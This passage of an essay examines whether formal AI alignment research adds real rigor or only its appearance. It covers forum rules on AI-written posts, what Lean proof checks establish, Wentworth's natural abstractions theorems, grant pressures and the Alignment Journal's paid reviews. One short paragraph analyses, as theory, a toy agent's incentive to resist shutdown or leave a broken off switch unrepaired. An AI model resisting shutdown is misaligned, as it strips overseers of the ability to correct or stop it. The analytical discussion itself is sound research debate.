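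That worry alone does not establish mathiness. Under the deletion test, a critic would have to name a claim Critch made and show that the definition lends it authority without supporting it. Excess precision can be useful in a first attempt, because critics can look for cases the definition gets wrong.

One commenter saw a tension between calling the field insufficiently rigorous and calling it too focused on rigor, and suggested analytic philosophy as a better comparison for formalism detached from reality. The two complaints are compatible, because an author can be precise about a mathematical object and vague about how it relates to AI systems, which is the slippage Romer described. Another commenter asked for more examples and listed work that didn't fit the description, including logical induction. A third argued that nobody can run experiments on superintelligence before it exists,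 so it is better to spend decades trying to invent a flashlight that shows what is behind walls than to map the ground under the street lamps. The newcomer accepted much of this and said the real target was theory that leaves its assumptions implicit.

One reply came from someone who had given a talk on agent foundations at a university in Tokyo. Since 2014, researchers have been developing mathematics that is supposed to apply to any agent, and since 2022 they have had language models that can at least simulate agency. The speaker asked why so few people had tried to find out things such as whether ChatGPT uses logical induction internally, when either a success or an explanation of why the mathematics doesn't help would be exciting. The speaker found it "a bit intimidating" to anticipate the reactions of the people the talk criticised, and so left the criticism in a comment instead of turning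 the talk into a post.

This is one person's account, but it is direct evidence that standing affects what critics publish. It also suggests how mathiness could survive on a forum without winning many votes. If the people best placed to question a formal research programme don't want to offend the researchers behind it, their doubts stay in comment threads and private conversations.

### LessWrong's rules on AI-written text

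Language models have made it much easier to write a post that looks like theory, so such posts are now weaker evidence of their authors' ability. By early 2025, LessWrong was receiving a growing number of posts and comments that seemed to be at least partly AI-written. In March it adopted a policy that barred first-time writers from including any AI-written text. Established users could include it, but they had to vouch for everything in the resulting text. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least one minute per 50 words and leave out anything they had not verified or did not understand.

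The time guideline suits essays better than proofs. At that rate, a 500-word proof requires ten minutes, though a specialist might need several days to check it. The requirement to understand the text is more demanding, but moderators can't easily tell whether an author meets it.

Of ten rejected posts listed in LessWrong's *Moderation Log* in 2025, moderators rejected seven under the heading "No LLM generated, heavily assisted/co-written, or otherwise reliant work" and one as "Not obviously not Language Model". One of the seven proposed a model of cognition and computation with three perpendicular dimensions of time: T1 ("causal linear time"), T2 ("event amplitude") and T3 ("processor breadth"). Its summary didn't explain why the amplitude of an event should count as a kind of time. Like McGrattan and Prescott's "location", "event amplitude" sounds like a quantity, but a reader can't tell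 how to measure it.

Moderators had rejected the other two posts as "Difficult to evaluate, with potential yellow flags". One introduced a "new paradigm" for evaluating AI reasoning. Rejecting posts that are hard to evaluate is a sensible way to handle a large number of submissions, but it leaves authors responsible for making their work easy to judge. An unknown researcher with a good but unfamiliar theory could get the same response as someone who submitted a theory invented by a chatbot, and might reasonably conclude that the next submission should look more conventional.

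LessWrong replaced most of the policy in 2026. AI output must now go in specially marked blocks, including human-written text that a model substantially revised and model-written text that a person edited. Light editing by a model is still acceptable. The moderators also said they would automatically screen posts by approved users, much as they already did for new users.

One moderator said the purpose was to preserve writing as testimony. LessWrong authors often report experiences, such as being surprised by a result or feeling that something was off. If a model wrote those words, they may not describe anything that happened to the author, and editing will rarely fix this. A second moderator was more concerned with how authors vouch for a sentence by writing it, which implies that it is interesting and belongs in the discussion, whether or not it reports an opinion. A user agreed and called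 writing something yourself a "proof-of-work", which is close to Spence's idea of a costly signal.

Some established users objected to the new rule. One researcher dictates his drafts, has a model turn them into prose in his own style, and edits the result until he is happy with it. He thought the rule would force him to label popular posts as AI-written, and suggested that authors be allowed to state instead that they stood by the content as if they had written all of it. The moderators found his posts acceptable, and their detection software scored all four of his examples zero, but they were less willing to rely on authors' assurances. One moderator said that people were surprisingly bad at judging whether they stood behind AI-edited text, and that users with high karma made this mistake too, though less often than new users.

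Another user defended the same method two-thirds of the way through writing a long series of posts. Later he reread the transcripts the model had cleaned up, found them "basically useless" for other readers and rewrote everything by hand. He mostly blamed his own dictation, which had seemed clear enough to him because he already understood the subject.

The EA Forum (2026) had tried asking authors to disclose their use of AI. Some disclosed it unnecessarily, while others posted low-effort AI text with a note claiming they had substantially edited and endorsed it. In July 2026, the forum began labeling posts automatically, based on a detection program's score.

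Detecting and labelling AI-written text helps readers decide how much effort an author has made. It is less useful for judging a theorem, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it. An author's testimony matters more for judging relevance, because a reader who can't assess whether a result bears on AI safety may want to know that somebody has thought hard about the question and honestly believes it does.

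A critic of the 2026 policy argued for allowing more AI text. In response, a moderator pointed to the list of rejected posts and argued that current models could not yet do alignment research on their own. The moderator expected that LessWrong would have to rethink a good deal if models became able to. In pure mathematics, models were producing original research on a large scale by October.

### What a proof checker establishes

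On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the 722 manuscripts, but none of the three withdrawn, came with code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language.

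If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and the accepted rules of logic, unless Lean itself has a bug. (It has had at least one serious one.) For most purposes this settles correctness better than a human referee can. But somebody still has to find out what the formal statement is. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean in mathematics, gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, and a careless version in Lean might claim that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3,

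aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the claim is false. Lean will accept it as a well-formed statement, but no valid proof of it can exist.

In that example people would notice the mistake, because nobody could finish the proof. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, since it may be easier to prove than the intended one. According to the Xena post, for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI released the code alongside the papers without claiming that it always stated the main theorem, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" and looked no further would have wrongly concluded that the main theorem had been checked.

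Checking that the formal statement matches the paper can be a large job. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The definitions needed just to state the theorem take up about 5,600 lines of code. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, which belong to none of the infinite families. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the proof works, because mathematicians already accept the theorem and a mistake in the list of groups would probably make the statement false and so impossible to prove.

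Physicists met a similar problem with OpenAI's proof that there exists a quantum Yang–Mills theory, the kind of theory used to describe the strong nuclear force. Early in November, the committee reviewing the proof was checking whether its definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) later reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the formal theorem offered as the test was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. A computer could determine whether the proof was valid, but Douglas and colleagues thought the hard question was whether it proved the theorem OpenAI had announced.

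In these cases, experts already knew what they wanted the definitions to capture, but alignment researchers often don't, because finding the right definition of "goal" or "agent" is part of the research. They also can't take a successful proof as evidence that the definitions are right, as mathematicians can when they already accept the theorem.

Suppose an agent gets utility U whether people shut it down or leave it running, and resisting shutdown lowers its utility by a small amount c. Resisting would leave it with U − c, so it never resists. Lean could confirm this in moments. The proof doesn't show whether anyone can train a system to have such preferences. It also leaves out a problem with the same assumption, which is that the agent won't repair a broken off switch if doing so reduces its utility by c.

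Proof checking could still help conceptual alignment research a good deal. In 2016, one of MIRI's outside reviewers spent time on gaps in the proofs of *Asymptotic Convergence*, and a Lean proof would have freed the reviewer to think about what the theorem meant. A checked proof also lets an unknown researcher show that her theorem is correct without asking anyone to trust her credentials. The risk is that forum readers will treat the check as a general mark of quality. A voter who can't follow the theorem can easily recognize the label "Checked in Lean", but may not notice that the check covers the part of the argument that was least in doubt. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release* that, even for pure mathematics, the mathematicians advising OpenAI called its release "the beginning, not the completion".

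### A physics paper that answered a different question

A 2025 physics paper shows that formalism suggested by AI can pass peer review without addressing the paper's stated subject. Steve Hsu announced that *Physics Letters B* had published a paper of his whose main idea came from GPT-5. The paper examines whether "nonlinear" versions of quantum theory, which change one of its basic rules, can be compatible with special relativity. GPT-5 suggested using an established formalism from quantum field theory, and the paper derives a criterion that compatible theories must meet.

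The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim first thought the paper was merely unnecessary, because work from 1990 had already shown that nonlinear theories allow signals faster than light. On closer inspection, he concluded that its criterion doesn't test for nonlinearity, although he considered the mathematics technically correct. According to *We are in the era of Science Slop* (Oppenheim, 2025), the criterion detects theories in which distant places affect each other directly, which obviously conflict with relativity, but misses nonlinear theories without such effects. When Oppenheim tried language models as reviewers, Gemini 3.0 praised the paper as a breakthrough until he mentioned the earlier work. GPT-5.1 flagged that the contribution wasn't new, but no model flagged that the criterion didn't fit the question.

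If Oppenheim is right, Hsu's paper is a nearly pure case of mathiness, because its main claim would be just as well supported without the calculations. Hsu replied that physicists still propose theories of this kind, that examining them through quantum field theory was worthwhile, and that one recent proposal failed his conditions, perhaps because those conditions were more powerful than Oppenheim thought. The case doesn't suggest that Hsu wanted to make a weak result look deep. Oppenheim believed that Hsu had published the paper to demonstrate what AI could do.

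Oppenheim expected many more papers to get through peer review because they "look technically correct". Woit (2025) quoted this in *Theoretical Physics Slop* and thought it too optimistic. In his view, fundamental physics already had strong pressures to produce worthless papers and no mechanism for recognising and suppressing them. A commenter on his blog hoped that mass-producing such theories with AI would become so absurd that journals would finally refuse to publish them. Woit replied that he couldn't see how a flood of papers would teach reviewers to tell worthless work from good work when they had failed to learn this over many years.

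## Independent researchers on short grants: the natural abstractions work

Independent researchers have to persuade funders as well as forum readers. They have no university or company to vouch for them on an application or to keep paying them between results. When a grant ends, they must win another, find a job or live on savings. Applying also takes time away from research, as Demski found after MIRI closed its agent foundations team.

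Accounts differ on how closely funders look at the work. In a LessWrong discussion about public money for alignment, John Wentworth argued that the field's funders have mostly understood the problem well enough to pick out useful projects. A commenter replied, citing conversations with grantmakers, that most decisions rest on "mostly superficial markers" and that grantmakers seldom examine technical details in depth. Both statements are testimony, and Wentworth has an interest in the matter because private funds have paid for his research. Both could be right, since a funder can understand why a problem matters without checking anyone's proofs.

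Wentworth's work on "natural abstractions" is a useful case because it is theoretical, has been supported by grants, and has had its mathematics closely examined by other researchers. In their latest paper, *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell thank the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many grants to individuals. The acknowledgments don't give the amounts or terms.

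### The hypothesis and the Telephone Theorem

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different minds learn to describe the world with roughly the same simplified concepts. A mouse fleeing a cat needs to track where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not each of its hairs. Other animals, people and AI systems would also find the cat's position worth knowing. If AI systems share most human concepts, it should be easier to interpret what goes on inside them, and perhaps to direct them towards things people value.

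Wentworth called this mainly an empirical claim, but to test it he needed a way to find the abstractions in a system. The direct method is infeasible for large systems because it requires recording, for example, how the patches of wood in one part of a chair depend on those in another, and that table grows exponentially with the number of patches. He hoped theorems would narrow down what to look for.

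One of them, the Telephone Theorem, takes its name from the children's game in which players whisper a message along a line. Suppose the message is a yes or a no, and each player mishears it 1% of the time. After ten whispers it is right about 91% of the time, and after a hundred about 57%. Eventually it is no better than a coin toss. A line of perfect listeners would instead preserve it forever. In general, if M₁ is the original message and Mₙ is what the nth player hears, then for large n it is almost always true that

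P(M₁ | Mₙ) ≈ P(M₁ | Mₙ₊₁)

Far enough along the line in a game of telephone, each player can infer nearly the same about the original message as the next one can. Almost all the information that will be lost is already gone, and the players pass on the rest. In the physical world, the "players" are layers of matter at increasing distances from an object, and the information that survives is a candidate for a natural abstraction.

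### Which claims the theorems supported

In *Natural Abstractions*, Lang, Jenner and Chan (2023) reviewed the programme after discussing it with Wentworth. They divided his hypothesis into nine narrower claims and wrote full proofs of the Telephone Theorem and one other result, for which he had given only sketches. They thought that intuition and examples supported many of the claims, but found that nobody had proved three of them: that different minds learn the same abstractions, that abstractions come in distinct units instead of blending into one another, and that abstractions are small compared with the systems they summarize.

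Wentworth had cited the Telephone Theorem for the claim about size. He wrote that for most physical systems, a much smaller summary can represent whatever information is relevant far away, and that this was "now basically proven", although he added that he had not yet addressed the summary's dimension. But the claim was that this dimension is small. The theorem also holds for a line of players who repeat a long message perfectly, where the summary is as long as the message. Without the theorem, a reader would have just as much reason to believe that summaries are small, so by the deletion test this is mathiness, even though the theorem is correct and Wentworth mentioned the gap.

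Wentworth had also written that only quantities that are exactly equal in two parts of a system can carry information in the long run. Lang, Jenner and Chan objected to this in an appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*. Suppose that in a game of telephone the chance of mishearing starts at 1% and halves with each whisper. The message then stays about 98% reliable however long the line is, yet no two neighbouring players can infer exactly the same thing about the original. Wentworth had discussed such cases in his original post, but a later summary left them out.

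Other gaps concerned what the mathematics described:

- **Infinite distances.** The Telephone Theorem applies only in the limit. The speed of a spinning gear is a useful abstraction for someone standing beside it, but not for someone in another galaxy.
- **Choice of variables.** Two particles that tend to be on the same side of a room share information about their positions. A physicist could equally well describe them by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and those two numbers may share none.
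- **Encoding.** Information theory treats a message and its encrypted copy as equivalent if the encryption is reversible, even when nobody could decrypt it in practice. Two minds could therefore have "the same" abstraction in this sense and be unable to translate between them.

Wentworth had also announced a proof connecting another theorem to natural abstractions. He told the reviewers that the proof was wrong and that he now thought the statement itself was 80% likely to be false.

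Nate Soares reached a harsher verdict in 2023, after questioning Wentworth throughout a delayed journey of about 36 hours and later online. One theorem turned out to apply only to infinitely many variables, so it was hard to see what it implied about an everyday concept like "window", since there are finitely many windows. Soares found the technical results "oversold and underwhelming" and thought they were suggestive only to someone who already shared Wentworth's intuitions. He worried that such claims erode the trust that lets researchers rely on one another's summaries. On balance, he was still enthusiastic about the research direction.

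Another acquaintance, who asked Wentworth every month or two how the work was going, had not felt misled. The acquaintance paraphrased his usual answer as saying that there was progress but nothing to show that would definitely convince anyone. People who could ask Wentworth in person were thus better placed to judge his confidence than people who had only his posts. One of the 2023 reviewers recalled that some junior researchers had an optimistic view of how far the work had got.

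### Wentworth's defence of rough theory

Wentworth agreed with much of the review. He accepted the points about encoding and infinite limits, and said he had been "a bit overexcited" when he wrote the passage about small summaries. He disagreed about the choice of variables, arguing that physical influences are local and so favour some ways of dividing up the world. One reviewer doubted this was enough, since a centre of mass is a reasonable variable for a physicist to use.

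They also disagreed about how formal the work should have been. Lang, Jenner and Chan wanted more precise statements and proofs once an idea had been introduced, so they were not complaining about decorative mathematics. Wentworth replied that researchers should add formality only when they have found the right kind. He had left his proofs as sketches because he did not yet know how to handle finite cases, and a full proof in the wrong setting would have been wasted effort. He thought academia rewards people for completing a proof even if it requires assumptions that match reality badly. He wanted to find the right answers quickly and leave defensible proofs for later.

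A reviewer agreed about academia and admitted they had "done stuff" in past papers purely to make them defensible, though it made no sense as a way of finding the truth. This is a rare first-person account of the motive, but the reviewer did not say whether the "stuff" was mathematics. The reviewer still thought more precision would have helped Wentworth reach true results sooner.

Both arguments have some force here. Writing out the Telephone Theorem in full showed what it left unproved, much as formalisation revealed Turner's mistake about power-seeking. But if the interesting cases are finite, as both sides came to think, a polished theory of infinite limits would have been of little use.

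### Natural latents

In their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell prove a result about finite cases. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations but may explain them with different hidden variables, or "latents". A latent is a *mediator* if, once you know it, neither observation reveals anything more about the other. For example, the bias of a die mediates between two batches of rolls. A latent is a *redund* if you can work it out from either observation alone, as you can tell a bike's colour from any small patch of a photograph.

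The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redund. Each observation contains the redund's value, and the observations share information only through the mediator, so the mediator must contain that value too.

A *natural latent* has both properties. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent, because any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to determine it, and distant chunks are nearly independent given the temperature. If Alice uses a natural latent, Bob's latent must determine hers, provided his is a mediator. No other kind of latent gives her this guarantee. Bob might use either observation as his latent, since each trivially mediates, so Alice's latent has to be recoverable from each of them.

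The theorem tolerates small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does it again with the same coin. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first is 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits about which side that was.

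The paper repairs some of the problems from 2023 and leaves others:

| Problem in 2023 | Position after the 2025 paper |
|---|---|
| Results held only in infinite limits | The theorems give error bounds for finite cases |
| Definitions depended on the choice of variables | The agents must agree on how to divide up what they observe |
| Mathematics ignored encoding | A translation must exist, but may be impossible to compute in practice |
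| Nothing showed that summaries are small | A natural latent is the smallest mediator, but can still be large |
| Nothing separated one abstraction from another | A gear's speed and temperature could still come as a single bundle |
| Nothing showed that minds converge | Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuitive argument, not a proof |

This formalism passes the deletion test, because only the proof shows that a guaranteed translation requires exactly these two conditions. The result's relevance depends on whether human concepts such as "harm" are natural latents over anything that people and AI systems both observe. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supported the programme, also paid for the fellowship where a conversation led to *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critique of the broader hypothesis.

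### The $500 conjecture

In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that they could use a simpler definition of natural latents without losing much. Suppose the temperature of a room explains both whether a mirror is foggy and whether someone has goose pimples. You can't tell the exact temperature from either observation, so the temperature is what they call a "stochastic" natural latent. But if the mirror and the skin both change at about the same temperature, you can tell from either one whether the room is above or below that point. That coarser fact is a "deterministic" natural latent. They conjectured that whenever an approximate stochastic latent exists, an approximate deterministic one does too. In May they offered a bounty on a related problem.

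Four months after the first offer, Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, published their own proof and closed the bounty. They had spent most of that time on the problem and expected the result to be foundational for nearly all their later work. Gillen and Harwood (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, describe how they found counterexamples to one step of the proof. Lorell helped them strengthen the counterexamples to show that the step's error could be arbitrarily large. He and Wentworth then added a notice to their post saying that they couldn't repair the proof.

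Gillen and Harwood still believed the conjecture and thought an automated theorem prover might settle it within a year or two. Seven months later, in August 2026, Lorell published a proof checked in Lean, after about a month of experimenting with language models. Another researcher, who had independently written a formal version of the conjecture by hand, confirmed that the proof covered that version too, which guards against Lean having verified the wrong statement.

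The proof guarantees a deterministic latent whose total error is at most 1,771 times that of the stochastic one. For two yes-or-no observations, such as the mirror and the skin, a latent that never varies has an error of at most 1 bit, so the guarantee is informative only if the stochastic latent's error is below 1/1,771 of a bit, or about 0.0006 bits. Contributors, some also using AI, later cut the factor to 96, which raises that threshold to about 0.01 bits. Lorell's numerical tests suggest that the true factor is close to 2.

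One contributor who had used a lot of computing power on the problem called it a fun challenge but didn't think it particularly important to the wider programme. Wentworth and Lorell had expected it to be foundational. The proof establishes that the theorem is correct, but people who know the subject well still disagree about its relevance.

### Did grants create pressure for polish?

Little in this record suggests that a researcher added theorems to impress a funder. For years Wentworth published sketches, told people that he had nothing conclusive to show, and defended his lack of polish. When he claimed more than his mathematics supported, it was because he read too much into rough results. The retraction also suggests that appearances weren't a strong concern, since Lorell helped to refute his own proof. The 2025 paper is much more conventional, with numbered theorems and worked examples,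 but having a finished result is a good enough reason to write that way. The record doesn't include the funders' side, so the confident descriptions of early results may have helped to win grants, whatever their purpose.

Wentworth was also well known by then. The conjecture's history suggests how much harder the same work might be for a newcomer. Imagine a researcher with six-month grants who has to apply for the next one two months before the current one ends, and who starts on the conjecture in April 2025. Her first application, in August, reports a proof. By the second, in February 2026, the proof has collapsed and she has nothing to replace it. The third, in August, reports a computer-checked theorem. Her research was sound throughout, but a funder who judged it by results would have been misled in the first round and might have dropped her in the second. She would have been safer with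 a problem that was sure to yield a small theorem every few months. (Longer grants would reduce this risk.)

### When experiments are easier to show

Besides proving easy theorems, researchers can play safe by working on other tractable problems. In 2024, Wentworth argued that the alignment field drifts towards such problems, and in the discussion of public funding he explained why he thought this was dangerous. If people can see a failure coming, they will probably fix it without much research. Researchers can also measure their progress on failures they can see. The failures most likely to cause a catastrophe give no such feedback, so researchers who go where feedback is good will tend to miss them. He allowed, however, that interpretability experiments could provide a foundation for harder work.

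He expected a large increase in public funding to make this worse, because the typical researcher's idea of success would decide who got grants. Another participant pointed out that France, which has many secure, publicly funded posts for mathematicians, had won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, while the much larger United States had won 15. The same participant added that Wentworth's own work resembled academic mathematics. A third replied that alignment researchers, unlike mathematicians, also have to answer the harder question "is this math even related to reality?"

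In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) made a related argument about which problems to work on. He called a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it and so are unlikely to deploy an AI system until it is solved. Solving such a problem may just bring deployment forward. An illegible problem won't delay deployment, so he thought researchers should work on those, above all by making them legible. He added that funders and researchers are likely to overlook the same problems that leaders do. His examples, in *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, include people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy.

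A commenter doubted that leaders would hold back a system over a problem they understood. The commenter also suggested that legible problems might be the more important ones, in which case Dai's advice would direct scarce talent to fruitless questions. Dai acknowledged Paul Christiano's argument that solving a legible problem can be a necessary step towards solving a less legible one.

Dai was writing about legible problems. Work on an obscure problem can still produce legible output, such as a theorem, which is easy to recognise as an achievement. But if funders prefer problems they already understand and results that arrive before a grant runs out, an experiment on an existing model will often suit them better than a theorem about idealised agents. Neither Wentworth nor Dai measured whether funding has shifted towards experiments, though someone could by comparing applications and awards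 for each kind of work over several years. Such a shift would not remove the incentive to look rigorous, because a benchmark score can be as irrelevant to the safety of future systems as a theorem, and a hurried evaluator may find it just as reassuring.

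## The Alignment Journal and its published reviews

An independent researcher who proves a result relevant to alignment needs an expert to read it and funders to learn what the expert thought. Forum comments depend on who takes an interest, and conference reviewers may know little about alignment theory. The Alignment Journal pays experts to review this kind of work and plans to publish a summary of their views with every paper it accepts. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues announced on October 22 that the journal was open for submissions (*The Alignment Journal*, 2026).

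### From ILIAD to ODYSSEY

The journal grew out of ILIAD, an alignment conference that drew about 120 people to Berkeley in 2024. In *Proceedings of ILIAD*, a 2025 progress report, the organisers wrote that some academics thought alignment work was sloppy and often reinvented existing ideas, while some alignment researchers thought academics were slow, avoided the hard problems and were "prone to fetishizing the trappings of academia". The organisers found substantial truth in many of these criticisms and wanted a venue that both groups would respect.

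Their first attempt was an issue of nine workshop papers, which took more than eight months to appear, though they thought two months should be the maximum. They also assigned each author two other submissions at random to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. Larger venues have a milder form of this problem. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) is giving up its single annual deadline partly because assigning all reviewers at once meant choosing them by availability, not necessarily expertise.

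For the second issue, tied to the 2025 ODYSSEY conference, the organisers paid for useful reviews and asked one reviewer of each accepted paper to write a public summary. The Alignment Journal has kept both practices.

### How a paper gets its summary

At the Alignment Journal, a senior editor usually recruits an "action editor" to run the review of each paper. The journal lists submissions publicly, and any researcher can volunteer to review one, though the editors decide which volunteers to accept. In October its home page listed four papers under review, with three of the nine reviewer places filled.

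Under the plans the Alignment Journal published in April 2026, reviewers and authors discuss the paper in private, and reviewers stay anonymous until the journal accepts it. One reviewer then writes one to three paragraphs for potential readers, drawing on all the reviews. The organisers reasoned that experts put a great deal of work into a review, and that most of it is wasted if the public learns only whether a paper was accepted or rejected. Publishing the whole discussion would preserve more of that work, but they thought it would make people less honest and more defensive, and would leave readers to read through disagreements that had since been resolved.

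The organisers told ODYSSEY reviewers to describe a weakness explicitly instead of calling something weak, and to avoid an overall verdict. Authors don't have to endorse the summary, but they can withdraw the paper if they can't agree on the wording with the reviewers and editors.

The Unjournal separates judgement from publication more fully than the Alignment Journal does. It pays experts to evaluate research hosted elsewhere and publishes their evaluations and ratings, but it is not a journal and does not accept or reject papers. The Alignment Journal still makes these decisions, partly because researchers need formal publications for their careers.

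### What reviewers earn

| | ODYSSEY, 2025 | Alignment Journal proposal, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | $200 | $100 plus $20 a page, excluding appendices |
| Excellent review | $400 | Twice the ordinary rate |
| Bonus for speed | None | $100 for each week before a four-week deadline |
| Writing the summary | $100 | $300 |

ODYSSEY's reviews cost about $850 a paper, which covers an average of 2.5 reviews at roughly $300 each and $100 for the summary. By April 2026, the organisers had not paid or surveyed the reviewers. The organisers had noticed that first reports arrived promptly and later replies were slow, although the conference deadline may explain the difference.

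Under the proposed scale, a reviewer earns $500 for an ordinary review of a 20-page paper, or $600 if it arrives a week early. An excellent review that arrives two weeks early earns $1,200, and writing the summary brings the total to $1,500. The organisers thought an average of about $3,000 a paper would be reasonable, since they put the cost of producing a typical American research paper at $50,000 to $200,000. On its home page, the journal now promises payment and a bonus for early reviews, but doesn't list the rates.

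The proposed scale pays more for quality than for speed. For a 20-page paper, an excellent review submitted on the deadline earns $1,000, while an ordinary one submitted three weeks early earns $800. The scale is less suited to formal work, because authors often put proofs in an appendix, which doesn't count towards the paper's length. A reviewer who checks a nine-page paper with 40 pages of proofs in the appendix would start from $280. The organisers said they might adjust the page count in such cases.

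The organisers also listed several worries about paying reviewers at all. Reviewers might resent an editor's opinion of their work, or suspect that favourable reviews earn more. Editors might be generous to their friends. Other academics might see the scheme as "just another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money". Some good reviewers, including many government scientists and foreign students on education visas, can't accept payment, so the journal intends to offer to donate to a charity of their choice instead. The organisers say they will change or scrap the scheme if payment has bad effects.

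### Do the summaries explain what a theorem leaves open?

The April post reprints three of the ODYSSEY summaries. One concerns Abram Demski's paper on when an agent that uses updateless decision theory (UDT) would want to rewrite itself to make decisions differently. Such an agent follows the plan that would have looked best before it observed anything. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, explained the two main theorems in words. The first is that in certain "fair" decision problems, an agent that trusts itself to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, just as someone who trusts herself to keep to a diet has no reason to lock the fridge. The second gives conditions under which that trust is justified.

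Herrmann then warned readers that the formalism was dense and the assumptions strong. One assumption is that different instances of an agent can recognise each other and coordinate. He added that readers hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs "anticlimactic", because the paper's contribution was to clarify concepts. He also wrote that the framework was built for proving things about UDT, which limits its use for comparing UDT with rival theories. A non-specialist can learn from these comments that the paper doesn't prove UDT is the right theory, and that its dense notation is not a sign of deep proofs.

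Herrmann did not discuss whether the theorems matter for AI safety, including whether real AI systems are likely to follow anything like UDT or whether their rewriting themselves is a likely source of danger. Nobody had specifically asked him to. The organisers asked for caveats, strengths, weaknesses, implications and links to earlier work, and their instructions don't mention safety. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, had directly asked the advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers whether that work mattered for AI safety.

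Another summary distinguishes more clearly between a mathematical model and the world. *A Model for Scaling Laws of General Intelligence* states in its abstract that "general capabilities emerge abruptly at a threshold model scale", which a hurried reader could take for a finding about real AI systems. In a review that a funder with no mathematical training could understand, Rif A. Saurous explained that the paper works out how a system of fixed size would best divide its capacity between circuits for particular tasks and circuits that help with all of them. Nothing in the model learns, and it leaves out training, data and computing power. Saurous found the paper "somewhat heavy on algebra relative to intuition" and thought it unclear how far anyone should believe the model.

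The third summary, by an anonymous reviewer, is about a theorem on very wide neural networks with random parameters. The reviewer called the theorem a useful but fairly straightforward extension of known results, and distinguished it from a conjecture the authors also propose. The reviewer didn't mention that the theorem describes networks before training, whereas the systems people worry about are trained. Many funders would not know this, though a specialist would.

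The organisers chose these three to illustrate the value of the idea, so other summaries may be less informative. Authors' right to withdraw also gives reviewers a reason to soften their criticism. The organisers had worried about conflict over the summaries' wording at ODYSSEY but saw very little, which could mean the summaries were fair or that they were gentle. Only accepted papers get a summary, so an author whose theorem is rejected as irrelevant can submit it elsewhere without any public explanation of the rejection.

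### What the editors will accept

In September 2026 the Alignment Journal published correctness, insight and value as its three main criteria for papers. Correctness requires valid proofs, and authors must also state caveats as prominently as their seriousness warrants, in the abstract if necessary. An editor applying this rule could have asked Turner to explain early in his power-seeking paper when the theorems hold. Insight means advancing a principled understanding of intelligent systems. To meet the value criterion, a paper should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now.

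The value criterion comes closer to measuring relevance than NeurIPS's "significance" because it concerns value to readers who work on alignment. But the few people who work on a theoretical agenda could all find a paper essential even if everyone else doubts that the agenda is relevant to real AI systems.

Matching reviewers by expertise could make this worse. Someone who has spent years on UDT is the best person to find a flaw in a theorem about it, but has probably already decided that UDT is important. The randomly assigned ILIAD reviewers often lacked the expertise, but they may not have already made that judgement. The journal could get some expertise and some independence by pairing a specialist with a reviewer from a neighbouring field, and its organisers want to recruit from outside alignment.

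The editors also want each submission to make a claim whose significance would survive "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". This resembles the deletion test for mathiness, except that it removes the experiments and keeps the mathematics. Their examples of suitable claims include theorems, impossibility results and formal frameworks. They will decline without review work that reports findings about a model's internals but makes no formal claim about what such findings can establish. A researcher with a good experiment therefore has a reason to add theory, even if the experiment doesn't need it.

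The Alignment Journal has safeguards against rewarding the appearance of rigor. Its editors will consider a conceptual argument without theorems if it is "precise enough to be wrong", and they require a substantive advance in understanding, not just a token connection to alignment. How well these rules work depends largely on how strictly the editors apply them to papers with impressive proofs.

Their interest in negative results could reduce the pressure more directly. They invite counterexamples, refutations of published results, and attempts at formalisation "that failed for an articulable reason". Gillen and Harwood's counterexamples to Wentworth and Lorell's proof seem to be the kind of work they have in mind. A researcher on six-month grants whose proof failed would also have something to submit, if she could explain why.

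### AI-written submissions

The organisers did not expect poor AI-written papers to overwhelm the journal at first, but thought such papers could become a bigger problem as it grew. Jess Riedel, one of its two managing editors, said editors would initially reject low-quality submissions by hand, whether or not AI had written them. He did not know how soon the editors would need automated help.

In a post, the Alignment Journal proposed letting authors and reviewers use AI freely while holding them responsible for every claim they make. Reviewers would have to disclose their use. Editors would probably see a score from software that detects AI-written text, because text that is obviously AI-generated still tends to be poor. They would look more closely at a submission with a high score but would not reject it on that basis alone.

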